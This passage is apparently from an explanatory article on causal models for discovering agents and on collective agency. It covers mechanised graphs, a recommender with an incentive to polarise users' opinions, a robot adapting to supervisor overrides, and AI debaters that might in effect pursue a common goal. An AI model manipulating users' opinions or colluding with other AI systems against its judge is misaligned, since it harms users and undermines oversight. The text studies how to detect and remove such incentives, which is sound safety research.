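| position ignores choice, cheese mostly on the left | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |
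| payoff ignores position | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |
| payoff ignores position, mouse usually slips | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | neither |

Moving the cheese reverses the mouse's best decision rule, so there is an edge M_U → M_D. U has no children to cut, so the rule still responds to moving the cheese. The response disappears when the mouse's position no longer depends on its choice, because both directions are then equally good wherever the cheese is and the mouse has no reason to change its rule. These two results make the edge terminal.

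Making the mouse usually slip also reverses the best rule, so there is an edge M_X → M_D. But when the payoff does not depend on the mouse's position, both directions give the same payoff however icy the floor is. The best rule then no longer responds to how icy the floor is, so this edge is not terminal.

Other ways of cutting the variables give the same results. For instance, if the experimenter always carries the mouse to the right, both directions yield *q*.

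### From a game graph to a mechanised graph

If the modeller already has a game graph, with its decisions and utilities labelled, an algorithm can draw the mechanised graph without any experiments:

1. Give every variable V a mechanism variable M_V, with an arrow from M_V to V.
2. Pick a decision D and another variable V. Apply the graphical test for strategic relevance, which adds an extra parent to V and looks for an open path from it to the utilities that the agent can affect at D. If there is one, draw M_V → M_D.
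3. If V is one of this agent's utilities, and a directed path runs from D to V without passing through another of the agent's utilities, mark the edge as terminal.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other variable V, and then for every other decision.

The printed pseudocode of Kenton and colleagues omits the condition in step 3 that V must be a utility, although their text includes it. Without this condition, the algorithm would mark M_X → M_D as terminal in the mouse example, because a directed path runs from D to X.

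For the job-market game, the algorithm draws five mechanism edges:

- M_U1 → M_D1 (terminal)
- M_D2 → M_D1
- M_U2 → M_D2 (terminal)
- M_D1 → M_D2
- M_T → M_D2

These are the five strategically relevant arrows from before. The sixth arrow in the best-response graph, from the share of hard-working people to the worker's rule, does not appear here.

The reverse algorithm starts from a mechanised graph with its terminal edges marked. It labels a variable V a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism M_V, and a utility if one leaves M_V. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if terminal edges connect their mechanisms, directly or through other mechanisms. In the job-market game, this gives one agent with D1 and U1, and another with D2 and U2. If the graph has no terminal edges, the algorithm identifies no agents and returns an ordinary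 causal graph.

### Finding the edges by experiment

A procedure called leave-one-out discovery can produce the mechanised graph. To test for an edge from W to V, the experimenter fixes every variable except V, then changes only W and checks whether the distribution of V changes. Repeating this for all pairs of variables gives the whole graph. The two tests above then identify the terminal edges.

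The mouse example has six variables, so there are 30 ordered pairs to test. The procedure should find seven edges: two at the object level, three functional edges and two between mechanisms. Confirming an edge requires finding only one setting of the other variables in which V responds, but ruling one out requires checking every setting.

Separating what an agent observes from what its decision rule responds to can also correct a game graph. Kenton and colleagues redraw a model by Langlois and Everitt in which a human may override an agent's action. In the earlier model, an arrow ran from the override to a node for the agent's policy. A reader could take this to mean that the agent sees, before acting, whether the human will override it. In the mechanised version, an edge runs from the mechanism that governs overrides to the agent's decision rule, because an agent that has learned when people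 override it may choose differently. The decision itself has no information edge from the override.

### The five assumptions

Kenton and colleagues prove that leave-one-out discovery, followed by the reverse algorithm, recovers the correct game graph under five assumptions:

1. **Separate agents.** Link each decision to those of its agent's utilities that it can affect without going through another of that agent's utilities. Each agent's decisions and utilities must then form one connected group, with at least one of each, and no links may connect different agents.
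2. **Subgame-perfect play.** Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, every agent chooses the best option after every possible observation.
3. **Fixed tie-breaking.** Each agent has an order of preference among its decision rules and picks the first one in this order that is optimal.
4. **No terminal edges into other mechanisms.** Only the mechanisms of decisions may have incoming terminal edges.
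5. **Unrestricted interventions.** The experimenter can set M_V so that V is any deterministic function of its parents.

The proof that the method finds every decision uses an experiment. By the first assumption, a path leads from the decision D to one of the agent's utilities, U. The experimenter makes each variable on this path copy the previous one, so that U equals D, and stops everything else from responding to D. The agent then chooses D = 1, but switches to D = 0 if the experimenter changes U to 1 − D. The mechanism of U therefore has an edge to the agent's decision rule. When the experimenter cuts D off from its effects, every rule is equally good, so the agent keeps the same one and the edge counts as terminal.

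The proof must also show that a variable W that is not a utility never gets an outgoing terminal edge. By the fourth assumption, such an edge could only lead to a decision rule. With W's children cut off and the other mechanisms fixed, W cannot influence the agent's expected payoff, because it is not part of that payoff. Changing M_W therefore leaves the same rules optimal, and tie-breaking again ensures that the agent keeps its rule.

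The edges the experimenter finds depend on whether the players use subgame-perfect strategies. Suppose the incumbent in the entry game only plays a best response, and chooses "fight" whenever that is one. It adopts "fight" when the entrant always stays out, and switches to accommodating if the experimenter makes the entrant come in. The experiment would then reveal an edge from the entrant's rule to the incumbent's that the graphical test does not predict. Under subgame-perfect play, the incumbent's rule would be to accommodate an entrant in both cases.

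Without fixed tie-breaking, the method can also fail to recognise an agent. Suppose a mouse always walks towards the side where the cheese is more likely to be, even when the floor is so icy that its choice makes no difference. Its decision rule would still respond to the cheese after the experimenter cut D off from X, so M_U → M_D would not be terminal, and the algorithm would label the mouse's choice a chance variable.

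This assumption is hard to meet for trained systems. When several policies are equally good, the one a neural network learns may depend on the random numbers used in training. An experimenter could compare the distribution of policies over many training runs, but would then have to repeat every test many times.

The fifth assumption is also demanding. The experimenter must be able to reverse the mouse's payoff so that the mouse gains by missing the cheese, and the mouse must learn of the change. This takes a line of code in a simulation, but with people it would mean changing their preferences.

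### Shared and indirect utilities

Kenton and colleagues regard the first assumption as the most restrictive and give two games that break it.

In an assistance game, a robot helps a human whose preferences only the human knows, and both receive the same payoff. Terminal edges connect that payoff to every decision either of them makes, so the algorithm combines the human and the robot into one agent. Kenton and colleagues hold that the mechanised graph is still correct and that only its conversion to a game graph fails. They suggest that sufficient recall might help tell such agents apart, but leave this for later work.

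In the other game, Ann's action affects only Ben's payoff, while Ben's action affects both payoffs. Ann's *rule* can still affect her own payoff because Ben responds to it, as the follower responded to the leader's commitment in the earlier game. But the experiments that measure Ann's rule hold Ben's rule fixed, so nothing Ann does affects her payoff and she has no reason to respond to anything. The algorithm labels both her action and her payoff as chance variables.

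Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, raise a separate objection to using nodes for utilities at all. They imagine two agents who care about the number of bicycles in the world, one wanting as many as possible and the other as few as possible. If each agent had a utility node, the connection between the two nodes would be logical instead of causal. The paper therefore defines a utility function as a mathematical function of the ordinary variables, outside the graph.

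This avoids the logical connection, but the graph can no longer show a change in what an agent wants. Jørgensen and colleagues put a utility node back in for their own simulation, where the interventions change people's preferences.

### When the translations are inverse

Under the five assumptions, translating a game graph into a mechanised graph and back always returns the original game graph. By a separate lemma, the experiments reveal an edge from M_V to a decision rule exactly when V is relevant to that decision under the graphical test.

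An edge in the mechanised graph means that one mechanism matters to another under some setting of the rest, which need not be the current one. The graphical test can therefore find a mechanism relevant when it isn't in a particular game. In the entry game, for example, the incumbent's rule doesn't matter to the entrant's decision when the entrant would profit even in a price war, but it would matter under other payoffs, which the experimenter can set.

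Starting from a mechanised graph, translating it into a game graph and back is less reliable. With the help of the lemma, Kenton and colleagues prove that it returns the original if two further conditions hold:

- The graph could have come from experiments on a game that satisfies the five assumptions.
- Every mechanism with an incoming mechanism edge also has an incoming terminal edge.

A content recommender shows what can go wrong without the second condition. *Agent Incentives* proposed rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no incentive to change those opinions. In the game graph, the user's later opinions do not affect the reward, so the design looks safe.

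Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build the click model from data on past users. If users reacted differently to recommendations, the data would change, and so would the predicted clicks. This adds a mechanism edge from the user's later opinions, H, to the reward, U:

M_H → M_U → M_D

The recommender's rule then adapts to how its recommendations influence people. M_H → M_U is not terminal, because the click model changes with the data whether or not U affects anything else. The game graph cannot represent this edge, so translating the mechanised graph into a game graph and back deletes it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that an incentive analysis based on the game graph is reliable only if no mechanism other than a decision rule has incoming edges. If developers wrote the click formula by hand, the edge would be absent and the original analysis could be valid.

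### Experiments on trained systems

Kenton and colleagues describe their method as the first for discovering agents from empirical data, but in the paper they apply it by reasoning through examples whose structure they already know. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have recovered a mechanised graph from a trained system.

One obstacle is the amount of computation required. A policy that no longer learns cannot respond to a change in its environment, so an experimenter has to train the system again for every setting of the mechanisms. The seven settings in the mouse table would take at least seven training runs. When a reader asked about the running time in the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' paper, one co-author guessed that it grows with the square of the number of variables, but said he had not considered this in detail. The number of pairs of variables does grow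 at that rate, but for each pair the printed procedure also goes through every combination of values of the other variables, and the number of combinations grows exponentially.

The same author wrote that an algorithm to list all the agents in an environment is not possible, "at least not yet". In his view, the main value of the work is that the experiment could be run in principle, which gives claims about agents a precise meaning. This claim is weaker than the paper's language about empirical data suggests, but it fits the evidence better.

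A related paper, *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), instead measures how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than random choice does. In its version of the mouse example, a mouse that sees where the cheese is and walks towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

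They also tested the measure in a simulated 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal without the wind blowing it over a cliff. The score fell towards zero as they made the agent's actions more random. These tests vary the agent's policy and its goal, but do not check whether a learned policy adapts when the environment changes. The paper suggests that checking for such adaptation, as Kenton and colleagues propose, might distinguish a system's true goals from ones that happen to fit its behaviour.

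Jørgensen and colleagues come closer, because they do intervene on mechanisms. They simulate five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their own country should pollute. Each intervention makes some citizens less keen on pollution. They test whether a simpler model, in which each country is a single agent with its own utility function, predicts the new pollution levels. A neural network learns to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The baseline always predicts that pollution will stay at its pre-intervention levels.

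| Voting method | Error of the country model | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| citizens pay for the effect of their vote on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| the median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| a randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The errors are averaged over the simulated interventions and summed over the five countries. Treating a country as one agent works well for the first two methods but not when a random citizen decides. Jørgensen and colleagues assume the edges between the mechanisms and calculate the citizens' votes as a Nash equilibrium. The simulation therefore tests whether a country behaves like an agent in a known graph, but not whether an experimenter could discover that graph.

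## How the choice of variables changes what counts as a decision, 2022 to 2026

The experiments that identify decisions and utilities start from a list of variables, and somebody has to choose the list. Kenton and colleagues show how much depends on this choice with the example of a thermometer. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or not. Three modellers who include different variables find different decisions and utilities:

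| Variables in the model | What the experiments find | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correctness | The blueprint changes if the factory interprets blueprints differently, or if the temperature scale changes. | blueprint | correctness |
| thermometer, correctness | The thermometer changes if the temperature scale changes. | thermometer | correctness |
| blueprint, thermometer | The blueprint changes if the factory interprets blueprints differently. | blueprint | thermometer |

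The thermometer is a chance variable in the first model, a decision in the second and a utility in the third. These results are consistent because the thermometer's mechanism means different things in different models. In the first, it is how the factory turns a blueprint into a thermometer. In the second, it is the distribution of thermometers produced, which also reflects the designer's work.

In general, if the modeller leaves out a utility, the method labels its parents as utilities instead, and if the modeller leaves out a decision, the method labels its children as decisions. For example, suppose a modeller of the mouse on the ice records where the mouse lands but not which way it chose to go. The mouse lands on the right 75% of the time when the cheese is mostly there, and 25% of the time after the experimenter moves the cheese to the left. Because the mouse's position adapts to the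 cheese, the method labels the position a decision, although the ice partly determines it.

A causal model can also include or leave out the process that created a system. Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. Designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a training process that produces a policy counts as an agent, but the finished policy generally does not, because it no longer adapts.

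### A recommender that learns from past users

*Agent Incentives* asks whether a recommender that maximizes clicks has a reason to change its users' opinions. The paper defines an *instrumental control incentive*, which an agent has on a variable X if influencing X is a means to its utility. Let U_{X_d} be the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under decision d, while everything else followed the agent's actual decision. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy,

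E[U_{X_d} | observations] ≠ E[U | observations]

A graph allows such an incentive if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility through X.

An invented example illustrates the definition. All users start out moderate, and the recommender can give them a balanced or a polarising feed. The polarising feed quickly turns half of them into extremists, while the balanced feed turns none.

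| Share of posts clicked | Balanced feed | Polarising feed |
|---|---|---|
| moderate users | 30% | 20% |
| extreme users | 10% | 60% |

The polarising feed has an expected click rate of 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 60% = 40%, compared with 30% for the balanced feed, so the recommender chooses the polarising feed. If opinions had stayed as they would have been under the balanced feed, the polarising feed's expected click rate would have been only 20%. Because this differs from 40%, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on opinions.

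*Agent Incentives* proposed removing the incentive by rewarding predicted clicks instead, as *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) had done. A model that correctly predicts moderate users' clicks gives 30% for the balanced feed and 20% for the polarising feed, so the recommender chooses the balanced one.

The example also supports Kenton and colleagues' objection about click models trained on past users. In those users' records, people who started out moderate clicked on 40% of the posts in a polarising feed, so the model predicts 40% and the recommender chooses the polarising feed after all. If the feed had turned only a tenth of past users into extremists, the model would have predicted 24%, and the recommender would have chosen the balanced feed. The recommender's policy therefore depends on how strongly recommendations change people's opinions, through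 the path M_H → M_U → M_D, where H is the user's later opinions.

The test for an instrumental control incentive does not detect this dependence because it changes the user's opinions but not the click model. Predicted clicks stay at 40% whatever those opinions are, so the two expectations are equal.

*Agent Incentives* partly anticipated the problem. It warns that the prediction must concern the original user and exclude the effects of earlier posts on opinions. It suggests training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if users saw it on its own. In the example, such a model would predict 20% for polarising posts, and the safety claim would hold. The objection therefore counts less against the design than against judging it by its game graph, which looks the same for both click models.

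The graphical test can be trusted only if no mechanisms except decision rules have incoming arrows, and the trained click model violates this condition. Kenton and colleagues list six later works that their objection affects. One is *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), which describes the test as a way to show either the possible presence or the "categorical absence" of an instrumental goal. A missing path can establish absence only if the analyst has also ruled out arrows into mechanisms other than decision rules.

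### Taking opinions as given

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a more exact procedure for removing the incentive. They call part of an environment, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to cause harm by deliberately manipulating it. Their agent scores each action by the utility it would bring if the delicate variables developed as they would have under some default action. The agent therefore cannot raise its score by influencing those variables.

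If the default is the balanced feed, the recommender scores both feeds as if users stay moderate. The balanced feed scores 30% and the polarising feed 20%, so it chooses the balanced feed. But if the default is the polarising feed, it scores both feeds as if half of the users are extremists. The balanced feed then scores 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20% and the polarising feed 40%, so it chooses the polarising feed. The recommender has no incentive to control opinions under either default, but the default determines which opinions it caters to.

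The procedure also requires stability, which Farquhar and colleagues define as side effects on the delicate variables being unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places, but not under clumsy or rough handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but say that proving stability is an open problem. Experiments cannot identify the required effects beyond a single time step, so the developers also need a causal model of how opinions change.

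Under the second default, the recommender polarises if the feed turns more than a sixth of users into extremists. Its policy still depends on how users react, so the path from M_H to M_D remains, but the recommender gains nothing by changing anybody's opinion. Kenton and colleagues say that such a path can be interpreted as goal-directed influence on the user. The example shows that it can also come from an agent that takes opinions as given, so the path is a reason to investigate a design but does not establish what the system is trying to do.

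### When a policy looks like an action

Langlois and Everitt drew an agent's policy as an ordinary variable, so the arrow into it from the human override could mean either that the agent knows *how often* people override it or that it knows *whether* they will this time. The difference affects what the agent can achieve.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route worth 3 or a slow route worth 2. A supervisor sometimes cancels trips on the fast route, and a cancelled trip is worth 0. If the supervisor cancels 20% of them, the fast route is worth 2.4 on average and the robot should take it. If the supervisor cancels half, the fast route is worth 1.5 on average and the robot should take the slow one. The robot's decision rule therefore adapts to the supervisor's cancellation rate.

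If a robot knew before each trip whether the supervisor would cancel, then with a 20% cancellation rate it would take the fast route on 80% of trips and the slow one on the rest, earning an average of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.8 per trip. An analyst who reads the arrow as an information edge would therefore overestimate what the actual robot can earn by 0.4 per trip.

Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to decide whether each variable is object-level or a mechanism, and to specify how they would measure and intervene on it.

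### Three graphs of an actor and a critic

In many reinforcement learning systems, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. In Kenton and colleagues' model, the action A influences the state S, which determines the reward R. The critic's output Q is a list with one estimate for each action. The actor maximizes the critic's estimate for the action it takes, Y = Q(A), rather than the reward itself. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the estimate equals the reward.

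Suppose the reward is either 1 or 0, and is 1 with probability 0.9 in a good state and 0.1 in a bad one. Action 1 leads to the good state 70% of the time and action 0 leads there 20% of the time. An accurate critic estimates the expected reward as 0.66 for action 1 and 0.26 for action 0, so the actor takes action 1. If an experimenter swaps the effects of the two actions, the critic swaps its estimates and the actor switches to action 0. But if the experimenter also holds the critic's estimates fixed, the actor stays with action 1. The mechanised graph therefore has the edges M_S → M_Q and M_Q → M_A, but no edge M_S → M_A.

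There are at least three ways to draw a game graph for this system:

| Game graph | Agents | What an incentive analysis finds |
|---|---|---|
| full graph with both agents | the actor, with utility Y, and the critic, with utility W | The single-agent test does not apply. |
| full graph with one agent | the critic, with utility W | No incentive to influence the state or the reward. |
| coarse graph A → S → R | the whole system, with utility R | An incentive to influence both. |

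The middle row is a mistake. It treats the actor's choice as a chance variable, and the graph has no arrow from Q to A because the actor does not observe Q before acting. As a result, no path from Q to W runs through the state or the reward, even though the whole system steers towards states with high reward. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this graph in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis based on influence diagrams.

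The error is visible in the mechanised graph, where the edge from M_Q to M_A means that labelling A a chance variable violates the condition for trusting the graphical test. Discovering the graph by experiment gives the first graph instead, in which the actor and the critic are separate agents. Kenton and colleagues say that incentive analysis would need a new multi-agent concept to capture the joint influence of actor and critic. They also describe the coarse graph as accurate but less detailed, though they do not prove that it is accurate.

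### Agents merged and agents missed

Discovering agents by experiment merges those that share a utility, such as the human and the robot in an assistance game, into a single agent. The merged agent would be odd because it would know the human's preferences when making the human's decisions but not when making the robot's.

Whether merging is wrong also depends on how the agents choose. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two agents each pick 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both pick 1, 1 if both pick 0, and nothing if their picks differ. A single agent making both choices would pick 1 twice. Two agents who play best responses might do the same, but they might also both pick 0, since neither gains by switching alone, and a model with a single agent would leave out this second outcome.

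The outcome disappears if each agent chooses assuming that the other will adapt, as the leader does in the commitment game. Jørgensen and colleagues call this *first mover rationality*. Both agents then pick 1, and the single-agent model gives the right answer. But if both matches were worth 2, each agent could pick either number and they might fail to match, so they would also need a common way to break ties.

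The discovery method has the opposite problem in the game where Ann can affect her payoff only through Ben's response. It fails to identify Ann as an agent. Ann and Ben each choose left or right without seeing the other's choice. Ben gets 1 for matching Ann, and Ann gets 1 if Ben goes right. If Ben learns Ann's rule and responds to it, she should always go right so that he does too. If her payoff changed so that she wanted Ben to go left, she should always go left. An experimenter who let Ben adapt would see Ann respond to her payoff. The published procedure holds Ben's rule fixed, so it cannot detect this response.

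Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use their rules in this way. The question matters for the method because such an agent violates both the assumption of subgame-perfect play and the assumption that each agent's actions affect its utility.

### A definition of an agent for any level of detail

Jørgensen and colleagues, in their paper of May 2026, ask when a coarse model may treat several agents as one. They take a behavioural view, on which a group is an agent if treating it as one predicts what it does. Their version of a mechanised model has two parts:

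- The mechanism variables form a deterministic structural model, which may have cycles. Each mechanism is a function of the others.
- The object-level variables form an acyclic structural model whose functions have adjustable parameters. The value of M_V is the parameter that determines the function for V.

Each solution of the first part sets all the parameters and so gives one ordinary structural model. If there are several solutions, the overall model gives a set of probability distributions. Unlike the approach of Kenton and colleagues, this approach does not assume a unique solution.

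The paper illustrates this with a game in which two people choose between opera and football. If both go to the opera, the first gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both go to the football, the payoffs are reversed, and if they go to different events, neither gets anything. Each person's mechanism is their probability of choosing opera. The paper lists three solutions, in which these probabilities are (1, 1), (0, 0) and (2/3, 1/3).

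Using functions instead of the rationality relations of Hammond and colleagues can lose the third solution, (2/3, 1/3). When the second person chooses opera with probability 1/3, every rule is equally good for the first. A relation allows all of these rules, but a function has to return one. So (2/3, 1/3) is a solution only if the first person's function returns exactly 2/3 in that case, and the second person's function returns exactly 1/3 when the first chooses opera with probability 2/3.

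A mechanism M_S is then an agent, relative to a utility function and a rationality relation, if, in every possible setting of the other mechanisms, it takes a value that the relation allows. By this definition, every mechanism is an agent relative to a constant utility function, since all its options are equally good. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its behaviour, given its object-level parents, differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

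This excludes a rock but little else. The click model that changes with its training data would still count as a non-trivial agent with a constant utility function. The definition is informative only when the modeller proposes a particular utility function that could fail to fit.

### When a group counts as one agent

To compare a detailed model with a coarse one, the modeller specifies three translations. The first assigns a set of detailed variables to each coarse variable, and may leave some detailed variables out. The second, τ, translates their values. The third, ω, translates interventions on the detailed mechanisms into interventions on the coarse ones. The coarse model is a *mechanised abstraction* of the detailed one if, for every intervention y that ω can translate,

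P(τ(V) after y in the detailed model) = P(V* after ω(y) in the coarse model)

where V stands for the detailed variables and V* for the coarse ones. In other words, intervening and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying and then intervening. The equation must also hold when nobody intervenes. If the models have several solutions, the two sets of distributions must be equal, and this is why the single-agent model fails for two best-responding agents who might both pick 0. The abstraction is *strong* if every setting of the coarse mechanisms corresponds to some intervention in the detailed model.

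A group is a collective agent if some coarse model is a valid abstraction and the group's node in that model is an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarse actor-critic graph meets both conditions, with the reward as its utility. In the example, the detailed and coarse models both predict action 1 before the swap and action 0 after it.

The proof covers only interventions on the variables the coarse model keeps. If someone froze the critic's estimates and then swapped the effects of the actions, the real system would stay with action 1. The coarse model has no critic, so it cannot represent this intervention, and an analyst who used the model anyway would wrongly predict action 0.

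The result also depends on an accurate critic. The critic's error depends only on its estimate for the action the actor takes, so its estimates for other actions can take any value in a best response. Suppose the critic estimates 0.26 for action 0 and 0 for action 1, and the actor always takes action 0. Neither can gain by changing alone, but the system earns 0.26 instead of 0.66. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude this case by giving the critic a function that returns the correct estimate for both actions. A real system would have to explore enough to learn those estimates.

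### Ruling a collective agent out

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. A coarse node cannot be a non-trivial agent in a strong abstraction if two conditions hold:

1. None of the detailed mechanisms behind the node responds to any other mechanism.
2. The translation of the node's parents loses no information.

The second condition is necessary because merging values can make a fixed mechanism appear to adapt. Suppose a lamp lights up when a signal is at level 3 but not at level 1 or 2, and a coarse model merges levels 2 and 3 into "high". If high signals shift from mostly level 3 to mostly level 2, the lamp goes from usually on to usually off when the signal is high, although its wiring has not changed.

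### What the voting simulation tests

The simulation of five countries that vote on pollution applies the same criterion approximately. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country, Q is the pollution of all five countries together, and a, b and d vary between citizens. When citizens pay for the effect of their vote on others, they report their preferences honestly and the country maximizes the sum of their utilities. That sum is Aq − Bq² − DQ², where A, B and D are the totals for all the citizens. It has the same form as one citizen's utility, so treating the country as a single agent is exactly right. Its best choice is

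q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q

Under this voting method, a campaign that makes citizens less keen on pollution works equally well whichever citizens it reaches, as long as it lowers A by the same amount.

For median voting there is no such proof, and the low prediction error is weaker evidence than it seems. The neural network takes the changes in all the citizens' preferences and returns one number per country, α = A/B. With δ = D/B, the formula above gives α = 2(q + δQ), so any pollution levels are an equilibrium for some values of α. A sufficiently flexible network could therefore fit any voting method whose result is fully determined by the citizens' preferences, even if the countries pursued no goal. When a randomly chosen citizen decides, the result also depends on who is drawn, which the network cannot predict.

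A stricter test would let each country's α depend only on its own citizens and check whether the country responds correctly to changes abroad. Jørgensen and colleagues use changes abroad to estimate δ, but their published errors for median voting do not show how well this worked.

### Learning agents and AI debates

The framework describes agents that have reached an equilibrium, however they got there. Jørgensen and colleagues note that agents who learn at the same time may never reach one and may cycle through strategies, which their models do not capture. They suggest representing agents that are only approximately rational with a rationality relation that accepts any rule close enough to the best.

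Jørgensen and colleagues are mainly concerned that several simple AI systems could together form an agent with goals that none of them has individually. An example is debate, a proposed safety method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. The method could fail if the debaters in effect pursued a common goal. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like the one above could help rule this out. However, that result requires mechanisms that do not respond to one another, which is not true of debaters that train against each other.
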